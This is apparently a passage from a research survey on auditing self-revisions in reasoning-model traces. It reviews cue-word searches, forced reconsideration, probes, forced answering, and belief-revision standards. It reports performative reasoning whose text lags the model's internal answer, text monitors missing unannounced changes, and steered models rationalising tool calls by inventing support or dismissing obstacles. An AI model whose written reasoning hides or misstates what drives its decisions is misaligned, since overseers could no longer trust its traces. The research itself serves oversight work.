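A lower success rate among revised traces does not show that revising did harm. Suppose a model attempts the delivery case 100 times. In 80 attempts it reads "delivery" correctly from the start, and 76 of these end in the right penalty. In the other 20 it misreads the term. It notices the mistake and revises its reading in 10 of those, and 6 of the 10 end in the right penalty. The 10 in which it doesn't notice all end in the wrong one. Accuracy is then 60% for attempts with a revision and 84% for attempts without one, even though every revision began from a mistake and could only help.

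Comparing attempts at the same problem does not remove this effect, because the model may still be more likely to shift its reasoning in attempts that have already gone wrong. The 8.3-point estimate could therefore come entirely from shifts that failed to correct those attempts. It could also include some harm caused by the shifts, and the regression can't separate the two.

Forced reconsideration comes closer to a causal test, because the researcher decides when the model reconsiders. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the model attempt each problem once, then queried it again with this text added: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Across 320,000 pairs of attempts, the answer changed from wrong to right in 50,574 and from right to wrong in 23,500.

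About 23% of the wrong answers became right, and about the same share of the right answers became wrong. Accuracy rose because the model had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% accuracy would get worse. Results for the larger models were also mixed. Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.97 points on a subset of the attempts, while Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.19. The paper's claim that triggered shifts "reliably improve performance" is therefore too strong.

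The smallest model gained 15.4 points on the fifth of first attempts where it had been most uncertain, as measured by the average entropy of its next-token probabilities, and 5.8 points on the rest. An auditor might reasonably ask for a second look in such uncertain cases. But the study did not include a second attempt with a neutral prompt. All three alternative wordings suggested that something might be wrong, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from reconsidering and how much from another prompted attempt.

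The second attempts also suggest that shifts and failure go together because shifts occur on problems that are hard for the model. With sampling randomness at zero, Qwen2.5-7B was right in 20.4% of first attempts that contained a shift and 65.5% of those that did not. After the prompt to reconsider, accuracy was 25.6% and 67.1%, so the model mostly failed again on the problems where it had shifted. Tests that insert a known error into a trace measure recovery more directly.

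### Comparing candidate answers

An auditor can search for answers instead of cue words. Using this method, Kang and colleagues found that models rarely change a candidate answer, and even more rarely correct one. Their extractor, a language model, reads a trace line by line and records each line that states or directly implies an answer to the question, without needing to solve the problem itself. In the delivery case, it would record "zero" and later "1,000", even if no "wait" came between them.

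People checked 426 extracted answers from 100 traces and accepted 94%. This check was larger and clearer than the one on shifts, probably because it is easier to decide whether a line contains an answer than whether a plan has changed. However, it measures only how often the extracted answers were sound, and gives little information about how many answers the extractor missed.

The small share of corrections can also mislead, because a trace may contain many stretches of checking, most of which start from an answer that is already right. Measured per trace, everything after the first candidate answer added between 1.4 and 3.5 points of accuracy and used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens. When Kang and colleagues stopped the model Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, they saved 29.9% of the tokens and lost 3.8 points on average. The loss was 5.8 points on the 2025 American Invitational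 Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the harder sets, so corrections matter to a user with a difficult problem even though they are rare.

More checking in the text does not mean that a model is better at correcting itself. The models checked more on easy problems than on hard ones. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces cut after either the first or the sixth candidate answer. The longer traces raised accuracy by about 4 points, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. When they varied the proportion of training traces that contained a successful correction from none to all, the chance that a wrong candidate would be followed by a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%.

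### Bursts of backtracking

Both methods so far treat a revision as a single event, but its timing may also matter. *The Shape of Overthinking* examines timing in 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, which attempted each of 60 AIME problems 100 times. The same model, with its extended reasoning switched off, labelled each line of a trace and scored how strongly the line backtracked. The paper counts a line as a backtracking event if its score reaches a threshold, and groups events no more than 500 words apart into the same burst.

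At the paper's middle thresholds of 50 and 60, between 77% and 84% of correct traces contained at least one backtracking event, as did about 98% of wrong ones. An auditor who treated any backtracking as a warning would flag most correct traces. The first event tended to come earlier in correct traces, at a median of about 2,500 words on the 2024 problems, compared with 3,500 in wrong traces. The gap was larger for repeated events. At a threshold of 50, correct traces on those problems averaged 1.2 bursts of two or more events, compared with 4.0 for wrong traces.

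Traces with wrong answers were much longer, which leaves more room for bursts, so the paper also compares traces at the same relative position. In the last twentieth of a trace, a line was still about six times as likely to be an event if the answer was wrong. The difference in bursts went in the same direction for eleven other combinations of model and problem set, though it was sometimes much smaller.

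These results are hard to interpret for the same reason as the shift rates. The averages compare all correct traces with all wrong ones, and hard problems contribute more of the wrong ones. The paper does not check the severity scores against human labels. Counting line by line can also split one revision into several events. In the paper's printed example, the model writes that its result conflicts with a theorem and starts to look for the mistake. This passage takes up four consecutive lines, which count as four events and form a burst.

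In practice, bursts are less useful for filtering traces than the averages suggest. Discarding every 2024 trace over 12,000 words removed 30% of them and raised accuracy among the rest from 73.2% to 80.6%. A filter based on bursts in completed traces removed 47% and reached 77.8%. A filter that saw only the first 2,000 words of each trace removed 22%, and 73.5% of the rest were correct, almost the same as with no filter. The paper compares this early filter with a rule that discards every trace longer than 2,000 words, which is easy to beat. Late bursts may help an auditor decide which finished traces to read, but early backtracking is a poor predictor of whether the final answer will be correct.

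### What a cue search misses

The results of a search for cue words depend on how a model writes. If the trace moves from "dispatched on 28 March, so on time" to "received on 3 April, penalty 1,000 euros" without comment, the search finds nothing. Training a model to write more concisely could remove many cue words without changing its revisions, so a drop in the count between two versions would be hard to interpret.

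d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that their detector can miss such changes. They had people read 100 maths responses without cue words, and the readers found no shifts. That is useful evidence, but if 3% of such responses contained one, a sample of 100 would still show none about one time in twenty. Since the judge found shifts in only 2.6% of the smallest model's maths traces, unannounced changes could be as common as announced ones. An auditor who wanted to rule this out would need to read several hundred responses.

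The software also passed only the first 4,096 characters of each trace to the judge, or roughly 1,000 tokens. This hardly matters for a model limited to 750 tokens, but it would leave more than 90% of a 15,000-token trace unread, including the late stretches where *The Shape of Overthinking* finds the clearest difference between right and wrong runs. A single yes or no for the whole trace is also of little use to an auditor when a model revises several times. The auditor would need to know where each change occurred and which claim it replaced.

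Combining methods would close some of these gaps. Comparing candidate answers catches many unannounced changes of conclusion, and a judge that reads every step can catch a change of interpretation before the model proposes an answer. However, neither method can find a change that doesn't show in the text.

### Tools for human readers

Someone still has to check the judge, and few people can read 15,000 tokens of reasoning attentively. Felder and colleagues built ReTrace to help. It splits a DeepSeek-R1 trace at line breaks and has another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, group the lines into phases. It labels passages within each phase as, for example, "Correction", "Re-examine", "Try Alternative" or "Abandonment", and adds short summaries. The reader sees either nested blocks or a timeline, and can click through to the original text.

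In a study, 18 participants wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with ReTrace than with the raw text, with a median score of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1. They also found the tasks easier with the timeline and reported a lower workload with the nested blocks. They did not work significantly faster, and they were no better at judging whether the final answer was correct. The study couldn't have shown much improvement in those judgments because the questions were easy, and 17 of the 18 participants judged correctly with the raw text.

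Participants also had to find the step where the model became confident in its answer, a task closer to an audit. Thirteen succeeded with the nested blocks, 11 with the raw text and 8 with the timeline. The study did not test whether particular revisions were real.

The labels can be wrong. Felder and colleagues print an annotated trace about a girl saving for a wallet, in which the model works out that she needs another 5 dollars and then checks the figure several times. ReTrace labels three of the checks "Correction", although the model fixes nothing and its answer stays at 5 dollars. An auditor who counted corrections from the labels would wrongly report three revisions. Readers should therefore follow the link back to the original text for any passage that matters to the finding.

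### Can weaker models follow the reasoning?

In audits at scale, most readers of the written reasoning will be other models, often smaller than the one under audit. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, test how much a smaller model gets from a reasoning trace. They show a weak model progressively longer portions of a trace that led to a correct answer and record whether it can finish the problem from each portion. The trace's "transfer utility" is the average success rate across all the portions. They used 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and law-school admission puzzles. The main weak readers had 3.8 billion and about 1 billion parameters.

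Across the 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh on transfer utility. Its traces are short, and a weak reader may need the steps they leave out. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first and third on transfer utility, so accuracy and legibility aren't always opposed. Longer traces generally scored higher on transfer utility, which weakens the case for preferring concise reasoning.

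Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether complete traces were right, because helping a reader reach an answer is different from helping it spot a mistake. They scored the judges with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged traces that were wrong with the share of wrong traces that the judge flagged. On maths problems that most of the models had failed, the mean F1 was 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B's. A judge that performs well on one model's traces may therefore perform poorly on another's, so an auditor should compare its verdicts with human judgements separately for each system.

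Transfer utility predicted the judge's performance well in maths but only partly on the law-school puzzles. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared after controlling for trace length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that small models lack the factual knowledge to check scientific claims, even when a trace states them clearly. They did not test human readers, and their results are correlations, so making traces more legible might not make them easier to check. The same limit would probably apply to contracts. A small judge given the defining clause and the warehouse receipt needs only to compare two dates, but it would need knowledge of the relevant cases if the meaning of "delivery" depended on case law.

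## Do written revisions match changes inside the model?

An auditor can use a text search to find the sentence "wait, the contract defines delivery as receipt", but needs a second measurement at the same point in the trace to determine whether the model's likely answer changed when it wrote those words. The auditor can cut the trace short and make the model answer, which is called forced answering, or use a probe to estimate the answer from the model's activations without disturbing the trace.

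### Training and reading a probe

To build a probe, a researcher collects many finished traces and labels each with the model's final answer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the activations h at one token and computes a score wₐ · h + bₐ for each possible answer a. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, leaving the model unchanged, until the highest score usually goes to the answer the model later gave. The researcher then runs the probe at each position in traces from new questions and plots how strongly the activations point to each answer as the trace grows.

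In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers from its reasoning about four-option exam questions. The probe was right only 31.85% of the time, little better than chance. A linear probe uses a single token, and most tokens in a long trace probably carry little information about where the trace will end.

An attention probe worked much better, with an average accuracy of 87.98%. It reads the activation hᵢ at every token i so far and learns how much weight to give each one. In its simplest form, the weight is αᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ), where q is a vector learned in training, and the probe predicts from the weighted average Σ αᵢhᵢ. Boppana and colleagues trained it on traces cut at random points so that it would work at any length. The same kind of probe trained on random labels reached only 28.24%, which suggests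 that the real probe was reading information in the activations rather than solving the questions itself.

Pooling over many tokens could make the timing less precise. Just after the model finds the clause on delivery, the trace still contains many tokens about on-time dispatch. A probe that gives weight to those earlier tokens might not detect the change until several sentences later.

Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other methods. For forced answering, they ended the reasoning early, started the answer for the model and read the probabilities of the four answer letters. They also gave each partial trace to a text-reading monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and instructed it not to solve the question but to name the answer the model seemed to be heading for, or "N/A" if the text was unclear. The probe and forced answering estimate what the model would answer, while the monitor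 estimates how much of that a reader could tell from the text.

### Easy and hard questions

The study covered DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. It used two sets of questions. MMLU-Redux mainly tests recall across 57 subjects, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering both predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative" because the text continues as if the question were open. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability above 90% as soon as the prompt ended. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading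 stayed the same. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answering were much less accurate at the start and improved more gradually.

To quantify the difference, they smoothed the curves, divided each trace into twentieths, and compared how fast accuracy rose for the monitor and for the other two methods. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer as quickly as the internal measure improved.

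| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is large for DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-OSS 120B's gap shrinks by less than half on the harder questions. The measure also compares slopes, not levels, so a probe that stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant amount would score zero. The monitor was instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so a monitor prompted to guess earlier might have caught up sooner.

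Smaller models showed less of this behaviour. In versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, average probe accuracy on MMLU-Redux ranged from 55% to 73%, and the gap between probe and monitor was smaller early in the trace. Boppana and colleagues think this is because the small models can answer fewer questions without reasoning.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced three open models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning on maths, logic and science problems. In most traces, one sentence raised the model's confidence far more than any other. With GPT-OSS-20B on one maths set, that jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The timing of the jump depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the problem. It came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for Gemma 4, depending on the problem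 set, and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers kept only traces in which the model failed without reasoning and gained substantial confidence with it, so the results leave out questions like the one on the New World Order.

Before the jump, the model often gave a different forced answer with some confidence and later changed it. An auditor could count these changes as measured revisions, regardless of how the text described them. After the jump, the text still contained plenty of hedging and rechecking, but the forced answer almost always stayed the same. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that most checking leaves the candidate answer unchanged.

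Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces to test which part affected the answer. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers up to the jump, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of the later numbers. However, changing only the later numbers left the earlier reasoning intact, so the model could still work from it. When they changed half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that late reasoning has little or no influence.

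### Written revisions and confidence

If much of a trace can be performative, its revisions might be too. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label each paragraph in which the model backtracked, reported a sudden realisation or reconsidered an earlier step. They then picked out the high-confidence traces, in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, these made up 215 of 522 traces.

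Written revisions were about twice as common when the model was less sure of its answer. High-confidence traces contained 0.020 revisions per paragraph, and the rest contained 0.045. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. Most revisions were reconsiderations, and explicit backtracking was rare in both groups.

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. But the overall rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.038 per paragraph, which implies that roughly 15% of its revisions came from traces where the probe never dropped below 90%. The comparison group also includes traces without large shifts, such as any that began at 80% and climbed steadily. Difficult questions could produce both low confidence and more written revisions, without either causing the other.

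Even with those limits, the result fits what d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found in much smaller models, where traces with a written shift were usually less accurate. Boppana and colleagues interpret revisions as signs of genuine uncertainty, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro see unstable reasoning rather than insight. Both can be right, because a model may write "wait" when it is unsure and still fail to find the correct answer. A written revision therefore gives an auditor some evidence that the model was uncertain during the trace, but weak evidence that its conclusion changed at that sentence.

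### Do they happen at the same time?

In some traces, the written revision closely matches the change inside the model. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe rose to 90% for the answer that would be correct in Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote that the two versions treat the line differently, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

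Across many traces, Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between written revisions and internal shifts. They defined an internal shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability from one paragraph to the next, then looked for written revisions within ten paragraphs. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a shift as in windows without one. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and written revisions were weak predictors of later shifts on both datasets.

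The paper contradicts itself on GPT-OSS 120B. The main text reports that written revisions tend to come before internal shifts, but the appendix shows the opposite order on MMLU-Redux, where written revisions followed 59% of shifts and appeared in 35% of windows without a shift. The results also changed considerably with the window length and the threshold. Ten paragraphs is a wide window, since at DeepSeek-R1's average rate about a third of such windows would contain a written revision by chance.

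Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found features in the activations just before "wait" that make that word more or less likely. Changing these features led the model to restart, double-check or express uncertainty, so the internal state at that point affects what follows. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined 146 episodes in which Llama 3.3 70B went off topic and then corrected itself. Features linked to backtracking began to rise before the written correction and peaked shortly after it started. But the researchers had picked those features by searching for terms such as "apologize" and "mistake", so the rise may partly reflect the words the model was about to write.

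The same word can also come before or after a change. *Oops, Wait* (2026) locates the point in each trace where the answer's probability jumps. A search for cue words would count every "wait" the same way, though one before the jump usually introduces an alternative and one after it usually introduces a check or a restatement.

### When the meaning of a word changes

The measurements so far track answers, but an auditor may also want to know whether the model's interpretation of a term has changed. In the delivery case, the auditor would need to detect the change from "dispatch" to "receipt" before the model recalculates the penalty. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied something similar in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model.

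The study used BlocksWorld, a puzzle in which the player rearranges stacked blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. In the disguised version, the rules stay the same but unrelated words replace the usual terms, so "attack" might mean "pick up". QwQ-32B solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles. Under one set of disguised names, it solved 35% of the same puzzles and used about 16,000 tokens per puzzle.

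Kharlapenko and colleagues made 15 sets of names for the same actions. At regular points in the traces, they averaged the model's activations wherever an action's name appeared, then subtracted the average over all the actions in that set. This left a vector for how that action differed from the others. In one set, "attack" meant "pick up". If the model were still treating "attack" as an ordinary English word, its vector should have little in common with the vector for another set's word for "pick up".

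The vectors for the same action under different names became more alike as the reasoning went on. Their similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, roughly when the model stopped examining single actions and began building sequences of moves. Vectors for different actions stayed less similar. So the model's encoding of a word shifted gradually from its usual meaning towards its role in the puzzle, and no single sentence marked the change.

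Similar vectors might still be a by-product of the reasoning, so the researchers tested whether they affected the outcome. They took vectors from late in successful traces and blended them into the activations for the same actions between tokens 1,500 and 2,500 of new attempts. From about the middle layers onwards, this raised accuracy more than blending in random vectors did. In the early layers, even random vectors helped. Vectors averaged over all the sets of names worked best. Gains were modest on average but reached about 10 percentage points in some cases. Subtracting the vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones did.

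QwQ-32B's base model showed nearly the same changes when it read QwQ-32B's traces, so the ability to adapt is not unique to reasoning models. Reasoning models differ in that they write the long text that prompts the adaptation. These results cover one model and one puzzle with four actions. The possible meanings of "delivery" in a contract are vaguer than those actions, and an auditor would need many labelled examples of each meaning to build a similar test.

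Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, found more evidence that the written text drives the internal changes. They trained probes to identify the correct answer, regardless of what the model went on to say, and applied them at successive points in traces from seven related models. The probes' accuracy changed steadily as the reasoning got longer on logic and maths problems, but stayed roughly level on factual questions that needed little reasoning. On one set of easy deductions, where the probes were almost perfect at the start, more reasoning made them less accurate.

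The probes' readings before and after the reasoning were only weakly correlated. For a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the correlation was between 0.05 and 0.29 on the three reasoning tasks. The earlier reading barely predicted whether the model would answer correctly, while the later one predicted it much better.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced a model's own reasoning with other text. Rows of dots, repeated copies of the question and reasoning about unrelated problems did not improve the probes' accuracy, although they gave the model at least as much text to process. When the model read another model's reasoning on the same problem, the results moved towards those of the model that had written it. The improvement therefore came from the content of the text rather than the extra computation. On problems like these, an auditor has good reason to read the trace closely, even if other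 traces are performative.

### Decisions that come before the reasoning

The opposite pattern appears in some choices about actions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a software tool in response to a request. They trained linear probes to predict the decision from the activations at the last position before any reasoning. A linear probe can succeed here because it always reads the same position.

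They scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks before either model had written a word. Scores dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and were nearly perfect by its end. The decision a probe predicted at the start matched the one it predicted at the end more than 80% of the time.

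High probe scores at the start don't necessarily mean that the model had already decided. The prompt lists the available tools, and a probe could do well by detecting whether any of them suits the request. *Why2Speak* (2026) guards against this by comparing its probe with a classifier that sees only the text. The model in that study decides whether to act or abstain, and the probe did no better than the text classifier until at least three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. The probe's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68 up to that point and 0.976 at the end. Early decisions are therefore not a general feature of reasoning models, so an auditor should check for them in each system and task.

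Esakkiraja and colleagues also tested for a causal effect. They took the model's average activations in cases with a tool call and subtracted the average in cases without one, which gave a "steering vector", v. Adding a multiple of v to the activations should push the model towards calling a tool, and subtracting a multiple should push it away. At the strongest settings, they reversed the following shares of decisions, with 100 test cases in each direction.

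| Model | Benchmark | Calls removed | Calls added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so the effect depended on the direction and not just on disturbing the model.

The reasoning often justified the new decision. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it described the same mismatch but concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on the category for 161 of the cases where steering had added a tool call. In 156 of these, the steered model had either invented support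 for the call or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it.

When steering removed a call, the model more often hedged at greater length or argued first for one action and then for the other. It did one of these in 61 of the 88 reversals on which the two judges agreed. To a reader, the switch from one action to the other would look like an ordinary written revision, but the researchers' vector caused it, and the text doesn't mention the vector.

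The judges knew which response came from the steered model, which may have encouraged them to see rationalisation. The researchers also kept adding the vector while the model wrote, even though it came from activations before the reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that this direction influences both the decision and the reasoning, but not that an early decision would have determined the outcome without further steering.

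*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) suggests that a similar problem occurs without steering. It compares a model's reasoning in cases where the model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. After statements about which source the model had relied on were removed, the two pieces of reasoning were still 96% as similar as pairs that reached the same answer. GPT-4o was an exception, since its reasoning changed with its answer. Most of the 71 reversals would have been hard to explain from the reasoning alone.

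### A readable signal may have no useful effect

Steering worked for tool calls, but a signal that a probe can read doesn't always give control over the behaviour it predicts. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* with ChainSearch, an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines six numbers to reach a target. The model writes each move and uses a special word, BACK, to mark a return to an earlier position. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters from scratch, which made it practical to test every layer and component.

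They labeled each point in a trace for whether the target was still reachable from the current numbers and whether the final answer would be correct. Probes for the second label were better than chance early in the trace and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end, so the activations contained considerable information about whether the attempt would succeed.

The reachability label warrants some caution, because the paper's own example of a dead end can reach the target. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the model multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450. The paper describes this position as one that cannot reach the target, but the remaining numbers give 3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10 = 25, and 450 − 25 = 425. The label for the final answer is easier to trust, since it depends only on whether the finished expression equals the target.

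The researchers then tried to improve the model by steering it towards "correct". They took directions from the probes, from the average difference between correct and incorrect traces, and from an optimisation that aimed directly at correct answers. None of these directions helped reliably. The best results from steering attention heads corrected 5 wrong answers on 256 test problems but made 3 or 4 right answers wrong. When the researchers steered more often, more answers changed, mainly for the worse.

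A test on 256 problems could miss a very small benefit, and a tiny model trained on one puzzle may differ from a large model.

 

The same split appears in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), where a classifier reading activations detected errors better than one reading the text, by 0.20 AUROC, but using its signal to intervene did not improve the reasoning. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) adds that detecting a corrupted intermediate step is different from predicting what the model will do about it. An auditor can use such a classifier to flag possible errors, but shouldn't treat its output as an explanation of why the model did or didn't revise its conclusion.

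### What a probe cannot prove

A probe may also detect a word the model is about to write rather than a conclusion it has reached. Just before a model writes a candidate answer, its activations must contain whatever produces that word, even if the model is about to reject the candidate. For example, just before the model writes "could the goods have been late?", a probe trained to distinguish "late" from "on time" might output "late" only because that word is coming.

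Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, measured this effect by training two probes on the same positions. Each position came just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate in a synthetic logic task, and before it had named the right one. The probe that predicted which candidate the model would mention next was correct 96.6% of the time, while the probe that predicted its final answer was correct 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

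The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on exam questions, using an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next mention beat its own by 23. The final-answer probe did well even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions that the model got wrong, it predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it was tracking the model's answer rather than the correct one. The two experiments differed in model, task, positions and type of probe, and Han and colleagues could not separate these factors because some of the probes did not train properly. An auditor should therefore run both probes on the system being audited before treating a probe's reading as the model's conclusion.

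Even a probe that predicts the final answer can't show when the model settled on it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that, in arithmetic, probes could read the relevant information throughout the reasoning, but the answer the model gave when asked directly usually became stable and correct only near the end. The paper recommends checking whether the model itself prefers the answer, whether that preference lasts, and whether interventions change it.

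Forced answering meets the first of these conditions, but the request for an answer is new text that could influence the answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that such a question may produce the preference it seems to reveal. Boppana and colleagues saw a possible case in two mid-sized versions of DeepSeek-R1, where forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning while the probe's accuracy did not fall. They suggest that the interrupted model was building a plausible answer from whatever it had just been working on.

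In the delivery case, after forcing answers and taking probe readings, an auditor could replace the clause with one that defines delivery as dispatch. If the penalty then returns to zero, the clause affected the conclusion. Neither the word "wait" nor a jump in the probe's reading could establish that.

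## Do models change their conclusions in response to evidence?

Replacing a clause shows whether it affected the model's conclusion, but not whether the conclusion changed by the right amount. Two established standards help assess the change. One limits how much of what it believes a reasoner should give up when it learns something new, and the other concerns the direction of its updates across many questions.

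### Giving up no more than necessary

The first standard, minimal change, comes from AGM, a theory of belief revision named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) outlines the theory, which represents an agent's beliefs as a set of logical statements. AGM gives rules for revision, which adds a new claim, and contraction, which removes a claim without asserting its opposite. In both, the agent should keep every belief that the change does not force it to drop.

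In the delivery case, the clause that defines delivery as receipt requires the model to drop its conclusions that the delivery was on time and that the penalty is zero. The clause gives no reason to doubt the price of the order, the 2% rate or the date on the warehouse receipt. A model would change too little if it kept the zero penalty, and too much if it began to question the receipt date.

*From Doyle to AGM* (2026) surveys criticisms of AGM, including that it assumes the agent fully accepts each new input, which would be a bad policy for an agent that sometimes gets faulty tool results. AGM also doesn't distinguish premises from the conclusions drawn from them, and its original rules don't specify how a second revision should depend on the first. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025) shows that an agent that accepts each new fact but otherwise changes as little as possible can fail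 to identify the true state of the world. Auditors can therefore use minimal change to find beliefs that a system gave up needlessly, but not to confirm that its final conclusion is right.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests contraction directly. In the simplest task, a model picks one of three candidates. A candidate with "priority" wins, and if nobody has priority, the highest score wins. After the model picks B, who has priority, the user withdraws B's priority and asks again. The answer should stay the same in the half of cases where B also has the highest score, and change in the other half.

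They ran this task and three reasoning benchmarks on ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy after the withdrawal, in per cent.

| Task | Should stay, direct answer | Should stay, brief reasoning | Should change, direct answer | Should change, brief reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priority | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI (tracking events) | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
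| FOLIO (logic) | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The priority task gives the clearest result because the models had answered every question correctly before the withdrawal. On the two logic benchmarks, they started at 63.1% and 52.7% accuracy, so some of the later errors reflect hard questions. In some of the written reasoning, a model treated a candidate's loss of priority as disqualification and compared only the other two. Telling models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 points in cases where the answer should stay the same. Fine-tuning helped much more, but mainly on the kind of task used in training.

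The models may have been responding to how they were questioned as well as to the logic. A person who withdraws a fact and immediately repeats the question seems to expect a different answer. A control that withdrew an irrelevant fact before repeating the question would help separate the two effects.

### Repairing a theory

Contraction tests whether a model keeps a conclusion that still has support. *DeFAb* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) tested whether a model can add an exception to a rule without losing the rule's other correct predictions. For example, a theory might include the rule that birds fly and apply it to two penguins and a sparrow. If someone observes that the first penguin does not fly, an exception for all birds would explain the observation but lose the correct prediction that the sparrow flies. An exception for penguins would correct the predictions about both penguins and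 keep the one about the sparrow.

Software can check such repairs exactly by computing what the theory predicts before and after the edit. Cooper and Velasquez gave six models 336 tasks built from the Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions, with each task presented in two styles. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all of them. Across the six models, 1,054 of 4,032 responses failed, but 652 of these broke the required answer format and 366 hit the output limit. Only 36 were correctly formatted but wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 tasks in one style and all 336 in the other, and all its failures were format errors.

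No properly formatted repair destroyed a prediction it should have preserved. The checker could detect such damage, since it rejected 34 destructive edits that Cooper and Velasquez submitted as a test. However, only 36 of the 336 tasks required this kind of repair, and an exception that names only the observed case also passes. In the bird example, a model could write that the first penguin doesn't fly and still predict that the second one does. The equivalent in the delivery case would be correcting the penalty on one order but still using dispatch dates for the supplier's other orders under the same contract. Cooper and Velasquez plan a stricter version in which the exception must also cover designated similar cases.

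### Predictable updates

The second standard comes from Bayesian statistics and applies even when nobody knows the right answer. A rational reasoner's expected future belief equals its current belief. This is the martingale property, which Zhou and colleagues proved for exact forecasts of a run's outcome. Single updates can be large, but the starting belief should not predict which way they go on average. A model fails this standard if, on average, it becomes more convinced of the answer it already favours.

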